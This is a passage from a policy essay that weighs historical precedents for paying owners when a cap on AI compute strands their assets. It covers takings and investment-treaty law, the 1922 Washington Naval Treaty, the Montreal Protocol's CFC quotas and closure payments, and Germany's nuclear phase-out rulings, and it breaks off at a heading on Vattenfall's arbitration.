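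Compensation for trade secrets could be far larger. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) held that secret pesticide data could be property, and that the government might have to pay for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. Developers could use this ruling to challenge Plan A's requirement that they publish their training code. Their case would be weaker than Monsanto's if the government had never promised them confidentiality. But forcing a company to publish its secrets would interfere with its property more directly than limiting the size of its training runs.

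None of these claims would necessarily stop a cap. An owner who says the federal government has taken their property can usually sue only for money, so the chips could remain off while the case went on for years. Joining an international agreement would not remove any duty to pay, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

### Foreign owners and investment treaties

A foreign company with an American data centre could make the same constitutional claims, and it might also have rights under an investment treaty. These treaties let investors take a host government to international arbitration for expropriation or unfair treatment. The United States has such treaties with about 40 countries, but not with China. American companies could use the same treaties against a foreign government that closed their data centres.

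Newer American treaties give owners little more protection than *Penn Central*. Their test for indirect expropriation uses similar factors, and they state that non-discriminatory rules to protect public safety will rarely count as expropriation. An investor would have a better case if a government closed foreign-owned sites but spared domestic ones, or broke a specific promise about how long a site could operate.

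Governments would also rely on security exceptions. Recent American treaties let a state take measures it considers necessary for its essential security, which leaves arbitrators little room to disagree. Older treaties often lack that wording, so outcomes under them are less predictable. After India cancelled a contract for satellite capacity in 2011, one tribunal accepted its security defence for the 60% of the radio spectrum India had set aside for military needs, but not for the rest. Another tribunal rejected the defence in Deutsche Telekom's claim over the same cancellation. States that agreed on a worldwide cap could avoid this uncertainty by declaring in the agreement that investors could not bring treaty claims over the cap.

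## The Washington Naval Treaty: a leading builder offers to scrap its own ships

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, governments destroyed their own warships, whereas in the cases so far they imposed losses on private owners. The country with the largest building programme was the first to offer to scrap ships. The United States, Britain and Japan had all planned new ships after the First World War. President Warren Harding invited them, along with France and Italy, to a conference in Washington to agree on limits.

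Charles Evans Hughes, Harding's Secretary of State, presented a detailed plan at the opening session on 12 November 1921. It dealt mainly with capital ships, the battleships and faster battle cruisers that carried the heaviest guns. The three leading navies would abandon nearly every capital ship they were building or planning, scrap many older ones and start no more for ten years.

### The American offer

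Congress had authorised 16 capital ships in 1916. By the time of the conference, shipyards had finished one, and the government had spent more than $330 million on the other 15, nearly as much as the navy's annual budget later in the 1920s. The 15 ranged from about 4% to 86% complete, according to the historian Thomas Buckley's essay in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994). Hughes offered to scrap all of them, along with 15 older battleships. The table gives the full proposal, taken from *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), the Senate's printed record of the opening speeches.

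| | New ships to abandon | Older ships to scrap | Total tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 (618,000 tons) | 15 (227,740 tons) | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 (172,000 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 (289,100 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) | 448,928 |

Japan would also drop plans for eight more ships that it had not begun. The United States would account for 45% of the tonnage in the table and 57% of the new tonnage. The sacrifices look more even as a share of the tonnage each navy would have had if it had finished these ships and kept its old ones. The United States was offering to give up 63% of that total, Japan 60% and Britain about half.

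Britain gave up less than the tonnage suggests. Nearly 30% of the tonnage that Hughes credited it with giving up came from four new battle cruisers that existed almost entirely on paper. Britain had ordered them on 24 October and 1 November, more than two months after the conference was certain to go ahead, and suspended the orders within days. The historian Matthew Wright, writing for the naval history website Navy General Board, argues that the cabinet had no serious intention of paying for them and wanted something better to bargain with than old ships already out of service. Wright also calls the orders a bet both ways, because Britain would have had to find the money if the conference had failed.

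### Existing strength as the baseline

Hughes also needed a rule for the size of the remaining fleets. He proposed grandfathering each navy in proportion to its existing strength, including the work already done on unfinished ships, so a half-built battleship would count as roughly half a battleship. This produced a ratio of 10:10:6 for the United States, Britain and Japan.

Japan's navy wanted a ratio of at least 7 to America's 10. Its minister, Kato Tomosaburo, argued that the country's geographical position justified a larger share. Hughes rejected any ratio based on need because, he wrote in a telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, such arguments would take the powers back to competitive building. He also said that a strict count of existing strength would have given Japan a ratio closer to 5 than to 6.

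That count depended on including unfinished ships. The table shows how large Japan's fleet would have been relative to the American one under different rules. The first three percentages are calculated from Hughes's tonnages, and the last is Buckley's estimate.

| Ships counted | Japanese fleet as a share of the American |
|---|---|
| Finished ships only | 63% |
| Finished ships and the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* | 68% |
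| Every ship in Hughes's plan, as if complete | 56% |
| Fleets in 1928 if all three building programmes went ahead | 90% |

If negotiators had counted only finished ships, and had counted the *Mutsu* as finished, Japan would have come close to the 70% it wanted. The United States counted partly built ships too, and so used the hulls it was offering to scrap to justify a larger permanent share. The 1928 estimate is much higher, probably because it includes the eight ships Japan had not yet begun. The United States therefore had a good reason to fix the ratio in 1921 instead of waiting.

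Japan accepted 60% in return for limits on Pacific bases, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Britain and the United States agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, and Japan accepted similar limits on its own islands. In Goldstein and Maurer's collection, John Maurer concludes that this gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Britain and the United States gave up little, because neither wanted to pay for the bases.

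### How keeping the *Mutsu* led to four other exceptions

Hughes's plan let each navy keep one very recent ship: the American *Maryland*, the British *Hood* and the Japanese *Nagato*. Japan also wanted to keep the *Nagato*'s sister ship, the *Mutsu*, which Hughes had listed for scrapping as a ship that was launched but unfinished. The Australian Press Association's *The Naval Ratio* reports that Japanese newspapers replied that the navy had already commissioned it. Maurer says Japan had hurried to complete the ship so that the conference would have to accept it.

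The talks stalled on 30 November. In another article for Navy General Board, Wright describes the private meetings that settled the dispute. On 12 December Hughes told Kato and Arthur Balfour, the leading British delegate, that if Japan kept the *Mutsu*, Britain and the United States would "have to build". The next day he proposed that the United States finish two battleships, the *Colorado* and the *Washington*.

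Balfour objected that Britain had nothing comparable. It had designed even the *Hood* before the battle of Jutland in 1916, and the newer American and Japanese ships drew on the lessons of that battle. He asked to build two of Britain's new battle cruisers, at about 48,000 tons each, and offered to scrap more old ships in exchange. Hughes insisted on a limit of 35,000 tons, and on 14 December Balfour gave way.

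The Americans later finished the *West Virginia* instead of the *Washington* because Hughes suggested completing the ship they had spent more on. *Between the Wars*, a history from the shipbuilder New York Ship, describes the *Washington* as nearly complete when the navy scrapped it.

| | Ships in Hughes's plan | Added | Given up in exchange | Final fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | *Colorado*, *West Virginia* | Two older battleships | 18 ships, 525,850 tons |
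| Britain | 22 | Two new battleships | Four older battleships | 20 ships, 558,950 tons |
| Japan | 10 | *Mutsu* | One older battleship | 10 ships, 301,320 tons |

The treaty's long-term limits rose by 5% for all three navies, to 525,000 tons for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan. Japan gained one excellent ship, but its tonnage fell from 60% to 57% of the American total because the United States gained two. Britain, which had almost nothing under construction, won the right to build two new battleships during a ban on building. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes*, American naval officers complained because this left Britain with a tonnage advantage of about one ship.

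### Conversion, cancelled contracts and scrapping

Harding stopped work on the ships before the treaty took effect. JFK+50's *In Anticipation of Naval Treaty Ratification* (2022), which draws on a newspaper of the time, says that the navy suspended construction of 14 ships on 8 February 1922, two days after the signing. The treaty did not enter into force until August 1923, and another 18 months of building would have greatly increased the waste.

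The treaty let each power convert two condemned ships into aircraft carriers. The stated reason, in the text printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States* (1922), was to save money. The United States converted two battle cruisers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, and finished two battleships, so it used four of the 15 hulls. If the $330 million was spread evenly over the 15, about $240 million had gone into the other 11. The real figure was probably lower, because the navy tended to keep the ships that were furthest along.

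That money had already been spent, and any payments to American shipbuilders for cancelled contracts came on top of it. A reliable total is hard to establish, and Buckley says no historian has worked out how much the United States saved overall. A full account would include the cost of running down naval shipyards, losing skilled workers and later training new ones. Naval spending barely fell in the 1920s, partly because money that would have gone into battleships went into carriers and aircraft.

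The British accounts are clearer. The four battle cruisers would have cost about £30 million, and the government saved all but about £2 million of that, according to Hansard (1926), the official record of debates in Parliament. The navy had paid £935,218 by 10 April 1922, all but about £60,000 of it for material that the two new battleships would need anyway (Hansard, 1922).

Some shipbuilders also received compensation for lost profit and overheads. A minister told Parliament in December 1922 that the government had paid only in a few cases, after close examination showed that it legally owed the money (Hansard, 1922). He would not name the firms or the amounts. Shipyard workers had a weaker claim. When an MP asked in December 1921 whether men who lost wages would receive anything, the minister declined to discuss it (Hansard, 1921).

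Within six months of the treaty taking effect, each navy had to make the ships that nobody could reuse unfit for war by removing the guns, ammunition, radio and other equipment, and either the side armour or the engines. Within 18 months, it had to sink them or break them up, though it could convert one into a target instead. Governments could sell the metal, but not a warship to a foreign navy.

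Hansard (1923) reports that by March 1923, five months before the treaty took effect, Britain had disabled 18 ships and sold 17 of them for breaking up. Few were a real loss to the fleet, because none of the British ships scrapped under the treaty had been in full commission during the negotiations. By then Japan had removed the guns from five ships. The United States had sold two old battleships and was dismantling five more, and its 11 unfinished hulls lay idle. As the 18-month scrapping period ended, according to Time, the Navy Department sent the State Department a list of the ships it had scrapped and sold. The list included the *Constellation*, the *Ranger* and other ships that had never gone to sea.

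### Why the United States agreed

Buckley's explanation begins with Congress. After an expensive war and a short recession, voters wanted lower taxes, and the Senate was considering a proposal to halve the naval building programmes of all three powers. Harding's advisers doubted that Congress would pay to finish the 15 ships, let alone to run them and build the smaller vessels that had to accompany them. Their doubts were reasonable. The Evening Star's *United States Navy* (1922) reports that in March 1922 the Navy Department warned it would keep only 12 of the 18 battleships the treaty allowed if Congress cut its staff to 65,000.

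The government could have saved the money by stopping on its own, but Britain and Japan would have remained free to build. Hughes offered to stop if they did too, and obtained equality with Britain and a large margin over Japan in exchange for ships that Congress might never have funded. He also wanted Britain to end its alliance with Japan, which it did in a separate treaty. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, an American delegate, made sure the Senate voted on that treaty before the naval one. In Buckley's view, critics who said the United States had given up naval supremacy were confusing the fleet it had with one it might have built.

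Harding could also benefit if the other powers refused. He had campaigned for a big navy and, according to Maurer, told a friendly journalist a month before the conference that if the other powers would not agree, the United States would join the race. Lodge did not believe that Britain or Japan would accept the plan. If they had rejected such a generous offer, Harding could have blamed them and had a much better chance of getting the money from Congress.

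Historians disagree about how much the treaty changed. Bruce Berkowitz, whose book *Calculated Risks* Maurer criticises, thinks it may have been irrelevant because domestic politics would have prevented heavy spending anyway. Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (2022) similarly argues that arms control usually ratifies decisions that states have already made. Maurer replies that attempts at a naval agreement had failed in 1919, and that most officials expected any deal in 1921 to let the United States finish its ships. Britain expected to build at least eight of its own in response. Maurer therefore thinks a managed build-up was more likely than the cuts that Hughes proposed.

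The evidence fits Maurer's view better for Britain and Japan than for the United States. All three governments wanted to save money, but Britain was prepared to resume building if the talks failed, and Japan would not give up even the *Mutsu*. Congress was less likely to have paid for all 15 American ships, so the real American sacrifice was probably smaller than 618,000 tons.

Timing also mattered. Maurer estimates that after another year of construction, the United States would have had three more battleships close to completion and seven other capital ships more than half finished. It might well have refused to scrap these ten in 1922, given that Japan would not scrap one nearly complete ship in 1921.

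### Half-built ships and half-built data centres

Negotiators of a compute cap would face the same dispute about what counts as existing strength. Suppose the United States has 75 units of computing capacity running and another 50 half built, while China has 15 running and four half built. Counting only working capacity gives a ratio of five to one. If half-built capacity counts at half its final size, the ratio becomes 100 to 17, or almost six to one. The state with more under construction relative to its working capacity would want to count unfinished capacity, as the United States did in 1921.

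"Half built" would also be harder to define for a data centre than for a warship. A warship's cost builds up over several years as workers add to its hull, armour and engines. A data centre's chips arrive last, so if chips and networking equipment take 65% of the budget, as at Alphabet, a site with half a building and no chips has used only about 18% of it. A cap agreed at that point would strand much less money than one agreed a few months later, provided that the owner could cancel the chip order. Britain inflated its claim with contracts that it suspended within days, and developers could easily do the same with speculative applications for grid connections.

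The comparison between battleships and data centres is weakest on income. A battleship earned nothing, and a British minister estimated that each of the four cancelled ships would have cost about £500,000 a year to keep in service. Cancelling them saved that expense for as long as they would have served. But closing a working data centre ends its revenue and reduces the government's tax receipts. The American offer of 1921 is therefore poor evidence that a leading power would give up its data centres as readily.

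Ownership also differs. In 1921 the governments that signed the treaty owned the ships, and the private firms that stood to lose money had contracts with those governments, so some British shipbuilders could recover lost profit. Most data centres belong to companies that have no such contract. In the United States, these companies would have to rely on the law of takings for compensation.

The naval limits were also fixed, whereas a falling stock cap would require further cuts. The ten-year ban on building protected the remaining ships because no rival could launch a better one, much as MIRI's proposed ban on research into faster chips would protect existing chips.

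## The Montreal Protocol: a falling quota, windfall profits and paid factory closures

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the closest precedent for a limit that falls on a schedule. The treaty ended most production of the gases that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light in the upper atmosphere and so protects people from skin cancer and cataracts. The main gases were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards. Two chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy ozone, and in 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica.

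### Production rights based on 1986

Negotiators used 1986, the last full year before they signed, as the baseline for industrialised countries. The original schedule required each country to hold its production and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut them by 20% by June 1994 and by half by June 1999, according to testimony from Congress's auditors (Hembra 1989, *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*).

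In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over middle latitudes as well as the poles. According to the Clinton White House, this finding led governments to reconsider the treaty. They agreed to a complete phase-out in London in 1990, and to an earlier end date in Copenhagen in 1992. The table shows how much CFC production each schedule allowed, as a share of 1986 output.

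| | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% | 80% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A company that planned in 1987 to make 80% of its old output in 1996 had to stop production that year, apart from a few exempt uses.

The voting rules made such revisions fairly easy. Two-thirds of the member countries could tighten the schedule if they represented at least half of the members' consumption, and their decision bound those who voted against it. Under the original text published by UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, the planned halving would also go ahead unless two-thirds of the members, with two-thirds of consumption, voted to cancel it. No country used half of the world's CFCs, but the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute. If negotiators copied these rules and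 weighted votes by computing capacity, the United States could block every reduction alone.

The limits covered only newly produced gas. As Pasfield and Paeffgen (2013) explain in *How to Enforce a Carbon Tax*, consumers could keep using stockpiled and recycled gas, so a household could run its refrigerator until it broke. The Montreal Protocol therefore resembled a falling quota on chip production more than a falling cap on the total stock of chips. It stranded chemical plants, but few of the machines that used their products.

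#### Transferring the rights

Countries could transfer production rights to one another for "industrial rationalization". METI, Japan's industry ministry, reproduces the treaty's definition, which covers transfers that save money or make up for shortages after a plant closes. At first, one of the two countries had to have made less than 25,000 tonnes in 1986. An amended text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lets any member transfer any part of its production, as long as the two countries stay within their combined limit.

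Within the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave companies the rights free, in proportion to their 1986 business. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988), DuPont received 46% of the CFC consumption rights, Allied-Signal 24%, the other three domestic producers together 26%, and importers the rest. The companies could trade these rights, so a firm with two half-empty plants could close one, or sell its rights and leave the business. The Hamilton Project's *A US Cap and Trade System to Address Global Climate Change* counts 34 participants and 80 trades by mid-1991.

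### How a quota can raise an owner's income

Suppose a company sells 100 million kilograms of gas a year at $1 a kilogram and spends 60 cents a kilogram on materials and energy. It has $40 million left to cover the cost of the plant and provide a profit. A quota then halves its output, and customers bid the price up to $2.50. Revenue rises from $100 million to $125 million, although half the plant is idle. The company spends only $30 million on materials and energy, so it has $95 million left. The extra $55 million is scarcity rent.

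The company would come out even at a much lower price, because an idle plant uses no materials:

Break-even price = running cost + (old price − running cost) ÷ share of output still allowed

In this example the break-even price is $1.40. A data centre saves much less by standing idle. If electricity and other avoidable costs are 5% of its revenue, rental prices must rise by 95% to make up for a halving of the compute it can rent out. If a stock cap falls by two-thirds each year, rental prices must reach 2.9 times their original level after one year and 8.6 times after two. Some customers might pay 2.9 times as much for essential work, but far fewer would pay 8.6 times. Higher prices cannot compensate the owner once the quota reaches zero, because there is no compute left to rent out.

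EPA officials expected CFC producers to make $7.2 billion in extra profit in the meantime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. DuPont said it expected no windfall and that a fee would slow its work on alternatives. The Federal Trade Commission's economists worried that holding CFC rights would itself slow this work, because the companies with the rights were also the most able to invent replacements, and selling a replacement would make their own rights less valuable. The economists recommended auctioning the rights so that the extra profit would go to the government. They also warned that the windfall might be small if customers bought much less at higher prices, or if companies could find no other use for closed plants.

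The EPA had chosen free allocation in August 1988, before the economists sent these comments. It considered free allocation simple and clearly lawful, whereas opponents might have challenged an auction or fee in court. Hembra therefore advised Congress in testimony to settle the question by passing a law.

### The tax on the windfall

Congress introduced a tax on 1 January 1990, starting at $1.37 a pound for the most common CFCs. That was about twice the price of the product, according to ILSR, an American research group. The Hamilton Project says the tax was mainly meant to stop companies from keeping the scarcity rent. The table's tax data come from Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993* and a sequel, *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*.

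| | Base tax per pound | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $1.67 | $580 million |
| 1993 | $3.35 | $757 million |
| 1994 | $4.35 | $612 million |
| 1995 | $5.35 | $515 million |

Revenue fell after 1993 because the quantity of taxed chemicals sold or used in production dropped from 375 million pounds that year to 135 million in 1995.

A tax can take scarcity rent without raising the price further, because the quota has already made the product scarce. In the earlier example, a tax of $1.10 a kilogram would leave the company with $1.40 of the $2.50 price. Its income would return to the original $40 million, and the government would collect the other $55 million.

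How much of the real windfall the tax captured depends on whether the quota or the tax limited production. The rights probably still had some value if companies produced as much as their quotas allowed, but if the tax made them produce less, the rights were worth almost nothing and little windfall remained. The evidence suggests that the tax limited production for much of the early 1990s. Boroshok reports that production fell faster than the treaty required, Hoerner credits the tax with helping to achieve this, and the Hamilton Project thinks the tax may have become the effective limit.

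The tax captured much less of the gain on stockpiles. After production ended, Americans held an estimated 90–150 million pounds of CFCs, worth $2.5–6 billion at retail prices of $28–40 a pound. The tax rose to $5.80 a pound in January 1996, only about 15–21% of the retail price. Distributors had costs to cover, but anyone who had bought early still made large profits. A stock cap would give the owners of spare chips a similar opportunity if it let them sell later.

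High American prices also attracted smugglers, who could get CFCs from developing countries, where factories could legally produce them for longer. Pasfield and Paeffgen report that in the mid-1990s CFCs were second only to cocaine among goods smuggled through Miami. Customs officers knew who was importing CFCs but not that importers needed rights, and the EPA, which knew who held those rights, did not know which other companies were importing. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap would similarly have to compare chip registers with sales and customs records.

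### Why the United States pressed for limits

DuPont accounted for more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It opposed regulation for years, but in September 1986 it backed international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain this mainly by the company's interests. American restrictions on aerosol sprays in the 1970s had left the industry with too many plants, and prices had barely kept up with inflation. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs and to face less competition. It had stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more while CFCs remained legal.

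Fear of domestic regulation also mattered. A DuPont manager and the head of the industry's lobbying group thought strict American rules were inevitable unless companies acted first. An international treaty would at least restrict American companies' European competitors too, and DuPont would support one only if it gave those competitors no advantage.

DuPont's later behaviour doesn't look like a settled plan to profit from a ban. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told senators that the science did not show a need for dramatic cuts, according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace. Less than three weeks later, after the scientific panel reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. In January 1990 it testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. But by 1991 its executives were encouraging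 the EPA to move faster.

The American government had its own reason to support the treaty, because by the EPA's estimates the country would gain even if it acted alone. The economist Scott Barrett cites the agency's cost-benefit study in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Following the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion. Americans would gain about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, and about $1.4 trillion if none did. These totals depend on very long forecasts and on the value placed on future lives. But even if the study overstated the benefit of acting alone fiftyfold, the benefit would exceed the cost.

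Barrett concludes that the United States had enough reason to cut production whatever other countries did. In this account, the treaty's main achievement was to draw in countries with weaker incentives by restricting trade with those that stayed out. The Climate Leadership Council's *What Fixing the Ozone Layer Can Teach Us About Carbon Import Fees* (2024) also argues that these restrictions removed the competitive advantage of staying out.

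Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gives more credit to diplomacy in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), which describes how scientists, UNEP and American officials built agreement before the evidence was conclusive. In his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson doubts that DuPont's hopes for profit explain the treaty. He emphasises the expert panels that later showed governments how quickly each industry could stop using CFCs.

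These accounts are largely compatible. The EPA's figures explain why the government wanted limits, and the prospect of domestic rules explains why DuPont preferred a treaty. New science best explains when the company decided to stop production, and the hope of selling substitutes made that decision much less costly.

Giving up CFCs was also a small sacrifice compared with limiting compute. Maxwell and Briscoe describe CFCs as a billion-dollar-a-year product, whereas the four companies in Fitzgerald's analysis expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. The United States would gain less from capping compute on its own than it did from cutting CFCs, because a rival could still build the systems the cap was meant to prevent.

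### Paying China, India and Russia to close their factories

Developing countries argued that they had not caused the problem, since industrialised countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs. They received an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, money from a Multilateral Fund financed by richer states. The fund covers the extra costs of complying, such as new equipment for a refrigerator manufacturer, and pays producers to close their factories.

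In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end CFC production by 2010. The 1999 production ceilings were about 45,000 tonnes in China and 22,600 in India, so the payments were roughly $3,300 and $3,600 for each tonne of annual output. Both governments accepted ceilings that fell every year. The fund released the money in instalments after auditors checked production, and it could reduce a payment if a country missed its target. Owners had to dismantle closed plants and destroy essential equipment so that nobody could restart them. Both countries also agreed that the payments settled their claims for closing CFC production. China stopped most production in 2007 and India in 2008, both ahead of schedule.

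Russia was not eligible for the fund because the treaty classed it as an industrialised country. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia could not meet the 1996 deadline and became an important source of smuggled CFCs. Ten donor countries and the Global Environment Facility, an international environmental fund, arranged a separate package of somewhat under $30 million through the World Bank. Russia's seven producers had closed by the end of 2000.

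The money therefore went to countries that could otherwise have kept producing after the leaders stopped. The United States was the fund's largest contributor, and it taxed its own producers instead of compensating them. If the United States demanded payment under a compute cap, it would reverse this arrangement, because the country with the most computing capacity would be asking poorer countries, or its own taxpayers, for money.

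Late baselines also gave developing countries a reason to expand CFC production. The treaty based their first limits on average output in 1995–1997, long after they knew that limits were coming. Kaplow (2010) identifies the same problem with pollution permits in general, because companies have less reason to cut emissions beforehand if they expect higher emissions to bring them more free permits. Growing demand for refrigerators would have increased Chinese and Indian production anyway, so the effect of the baseline is hard to isolate.

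Closing known factories did not prevent new ones from opening. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. In 2019 Rigby and colleagues traced around half or more of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. Scientists found this illegal production because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, whereas a hidden cluster of chips releases nothing comparable.

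### Payment for destroying HFC-23

A different payment scheme gave factories a reason to produce more waste. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that damages the ozone layer less than CFCs do. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, factories in developing countries could destroy HFC-23 and earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The official figure at the time was 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of HFC-23. The factories sold the credits to companies and governments in richer countries.

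Suppose a factory makes 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 and three tonnes of HFC-23. If it destroys the HFC-23 and sells the credits at €10 each, it receives €351,000, or about €3,500 per tonne of refrigerant. Michael Wara estimated in *Is the global carbon market working?* (2007) that factories could earn almost twice as much from credits as from selling the refrigerant. The credits would cost buyers about €4.7 billion, but installing and running the equipment to destroy the gas would cost less than €100 million.

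Officials foresaw part of the problem, so they limited the scheme to existing factories and capped credits according to past production. Even so, some factories generated less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits and more when they could again. The clearest evidence comes from Russia, where a related scheme had weaker safeguards. Schneider and Kollmuss found in *Perverse effects of carbon markets* (2015) that all the projects they studied for HFC-23 and another industrial gas increased waste production to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for extra waste.

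Changes in waste per tonne are better evidence than growth in total output. Demand for air conditioners was increasing, so factories would have made more of the refrigerant HCFC-22 in any case. But higher demand doesn't explain why a factory would produce more waste per tonne, since engineers normally try to minimise it. The number of factories is small, however, and the results don't show how large the effect would be in another industry.

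The European Union, the main market for HFC-23 credits, stopped accepting them in 2013, so factories that had relied on them had less reason to run the equipment that destroyed the gas. Stanley and colleagues (2020) measured record global emissions of HFC-23 in 2018, although China and India had reported that their factories were destroying nearly all of it.

The Multilateral Fund's closure agreements set a total payment for ending a known amount of production, so a factory that expanded afterwards earned nothing extra. Carbon credits, by contrast, paid for each additional tonne of waste gas. A chip buyback with no cut-off date would similarly pay for each additional chip. The buyback price would matter too, because at €10 a credit, factories earned far more from destroying the gas than it cost them.

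### Substitutes for CFCs and for compute

The cuts to CFCs were affordable largely because industry could replace the chemicals. CFCs had been only a small part of a refrigerator's price, and a refrigerator made without them cost a little more to make but still kept food cold. Some users did not need a similar chemical. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or changed their manufacturing so that circuit boards needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost one of its most profitable markets as a result.

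Substitutes also reduced the cost of tightening the limits. The American Prospect reports that the EPA's cost estimate fell from $3.55 a kilogram in 1988, for a 50% cut, to $2.45 in 1993, for a complete phase-out. *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000) compared forecasts with later market prices and found that estimates from 1986 were much too high for the two most common CFCs, while those from August 1988 appear to have been too low.

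The nearest substitute for compute is a better algorithm, and higher computing prices would give researchers more reason to look for one. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments could welcome the search for substitutes because new refrigerants helped them protect the ozone layer. More efficient algorithms, however, would help developers build the models that a compute cap was meant to prevent, so governments would have to lower the cap again or, as Scher and colleagues propose, restrict the research.

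Some customers could manage without new large models. A hospital might use a small model for reading X-rays, and many businesses could keep using existing models. Companies that sell these models could gain from a training-run cap and might support it, much as chemical companies with promising substitutes came to support limits on CFCs. Developers whose value depends on training ever larger models would have no such substitute to sell. Nvidia wouldn't either, unless it could design chips that inspectors trusted to do only permitted work and charge enough for them to make up for lower sales.

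## Germany's nuclear and coal closures: court-ordered payment and closure auctions

The Multilateral Fund paid for closures in poorer countries, but Germany has paid to close working power stations at home. It closed its nuclear plants by law and then spent a decade in dispute over compensation. For coal, it settled the terms of payment in advance, through auctions for most plants and negotiations with the largest owners of lignite plants. (Lignite is a soft brown coal that is usually burned next to the mine.)

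### Three nuclear laws in ten years

In 2002 Germany passed a law to end nuclear power, as the government and the power companies had agreed. The law gave each plant an allowance of electricity it could still generate, based on a working life of 32 years, and the plant had to close once it had used up the allowance. Companies could transfer allowances from older plants to newer ones, and no plant had a fixed closing date. The allowances added up to about 262 years of output from a single reactor.

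In late 2010 a new government called nuclear energy a "bridging technology" and extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. In March 2011 a tsunami caused three reactor cores to melt down at Fukushima in Japan. That summer the German parliament cancelled the extension and, for the first time, gave every plant a closing date.

E.ON, RWE, Vattenfall and the operator of the Krümmel plant challenged the new law in Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court. Its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) upheld most of the law. The judges found no expropriation, because neither the state nor anyone else had acquired the plants. But German judges can require payment when a limit on use burdens an owner unreasonably, and they have more freedom to do so than American judges. The court reached different conclusions about three losses.

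| Loss | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The extra 12 years granted in 2010 | No payment | Parliament had granted them as a matter of policy, not in return for anything |
| Allowances from 2002 that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use | Payment, longer plant lives or another settlement | The allowances were themselves compensation for the first phase-out |
| Money invested because of the 2010 extension | Payment or another settlement | Parliament had encouraged the investment |

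Germany paid nothing for by far the largest loss, the cancelled extension. It had 17 reactors in 2010, so the extension amounted to roughly 200 years of output from one reactor. The unusable allowances from 2002 came to 81,000–88,000 gigawatt-hours, or about eight and a half years of output from one reactor. E.ON and EnBW had enough reactor time left to use all their allowances. Krümmel, half owned by Vattenfall, had to close after 27 years instead of 32. The court noted that parliament could have avoided these shortfalls by staggering the closing dates differently, without moving the final one.

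By this reasoning, if a government gave companies a fixed compute quota in return for accepting the first limit, the quota would resemble the 2002 allowances, and a later cut might require payment. The companies' claim would be much weaker if the original bargain had said that the quota would fall.

### Why money spent in reliance on the 2010 law counted

Companies could claim for money they had spent preparing for the extra years of operation. They could not claim for the profit they would have made in those years, because the extension was a political favour that parliament could withdraw and they had had little time to adapt to it. The money they invested was their own, and the court held that they "were entitled to feel encouraged" to spend it and did not have to expect parliament to reverse itself within the same term.

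E.ON said it had invested several hundred million euros to extend its plants' lives (FluxEnergie, *E.ON welcomes ruling by Federal Constitutional Court*). RWE argued that it would have closed the Biblis A reactor in mid-2011, without further refitting, if the lifetime extension had not become law.

The court protected only investments made between 28 October 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry announced a moratorium. The governing parties had promised an extension a year before the vote, but the judges held that anyone who invested relying on a promise, or even on a bill before parliament, did so at their own risk. They also ruled that a company compensated for unused 2002 allowances could not claim again for the equipment it had bought to use them.

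Suppose a company spent €100 million on a refit during those months and expected it to earn €300 million over the extra years. The company could claim some or all of the €100 million, but not the expected earnings. If it had signed the refit contract two months before the vote, it would probably have had no claim.

Under this rule, a president's speech about winning an AI race would not protect a company that built a data centre in response, though a law promising that the centre could operate for 15 years might. A government planning a cap could also limit later claims by giving formal notice early, but companies might then rush to buy chips before the cap took effect.

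The court also accepted that Fukushima justified the closures, even though the accident had revealed no new danger in German plants. The judges said a change in public awareness can matter for a technology whose risks depend so much on public acceptance. A German government that restricted AI after an accident abroad could make the same argument.

### Vattenfall's arbitration and the 2021 settlement

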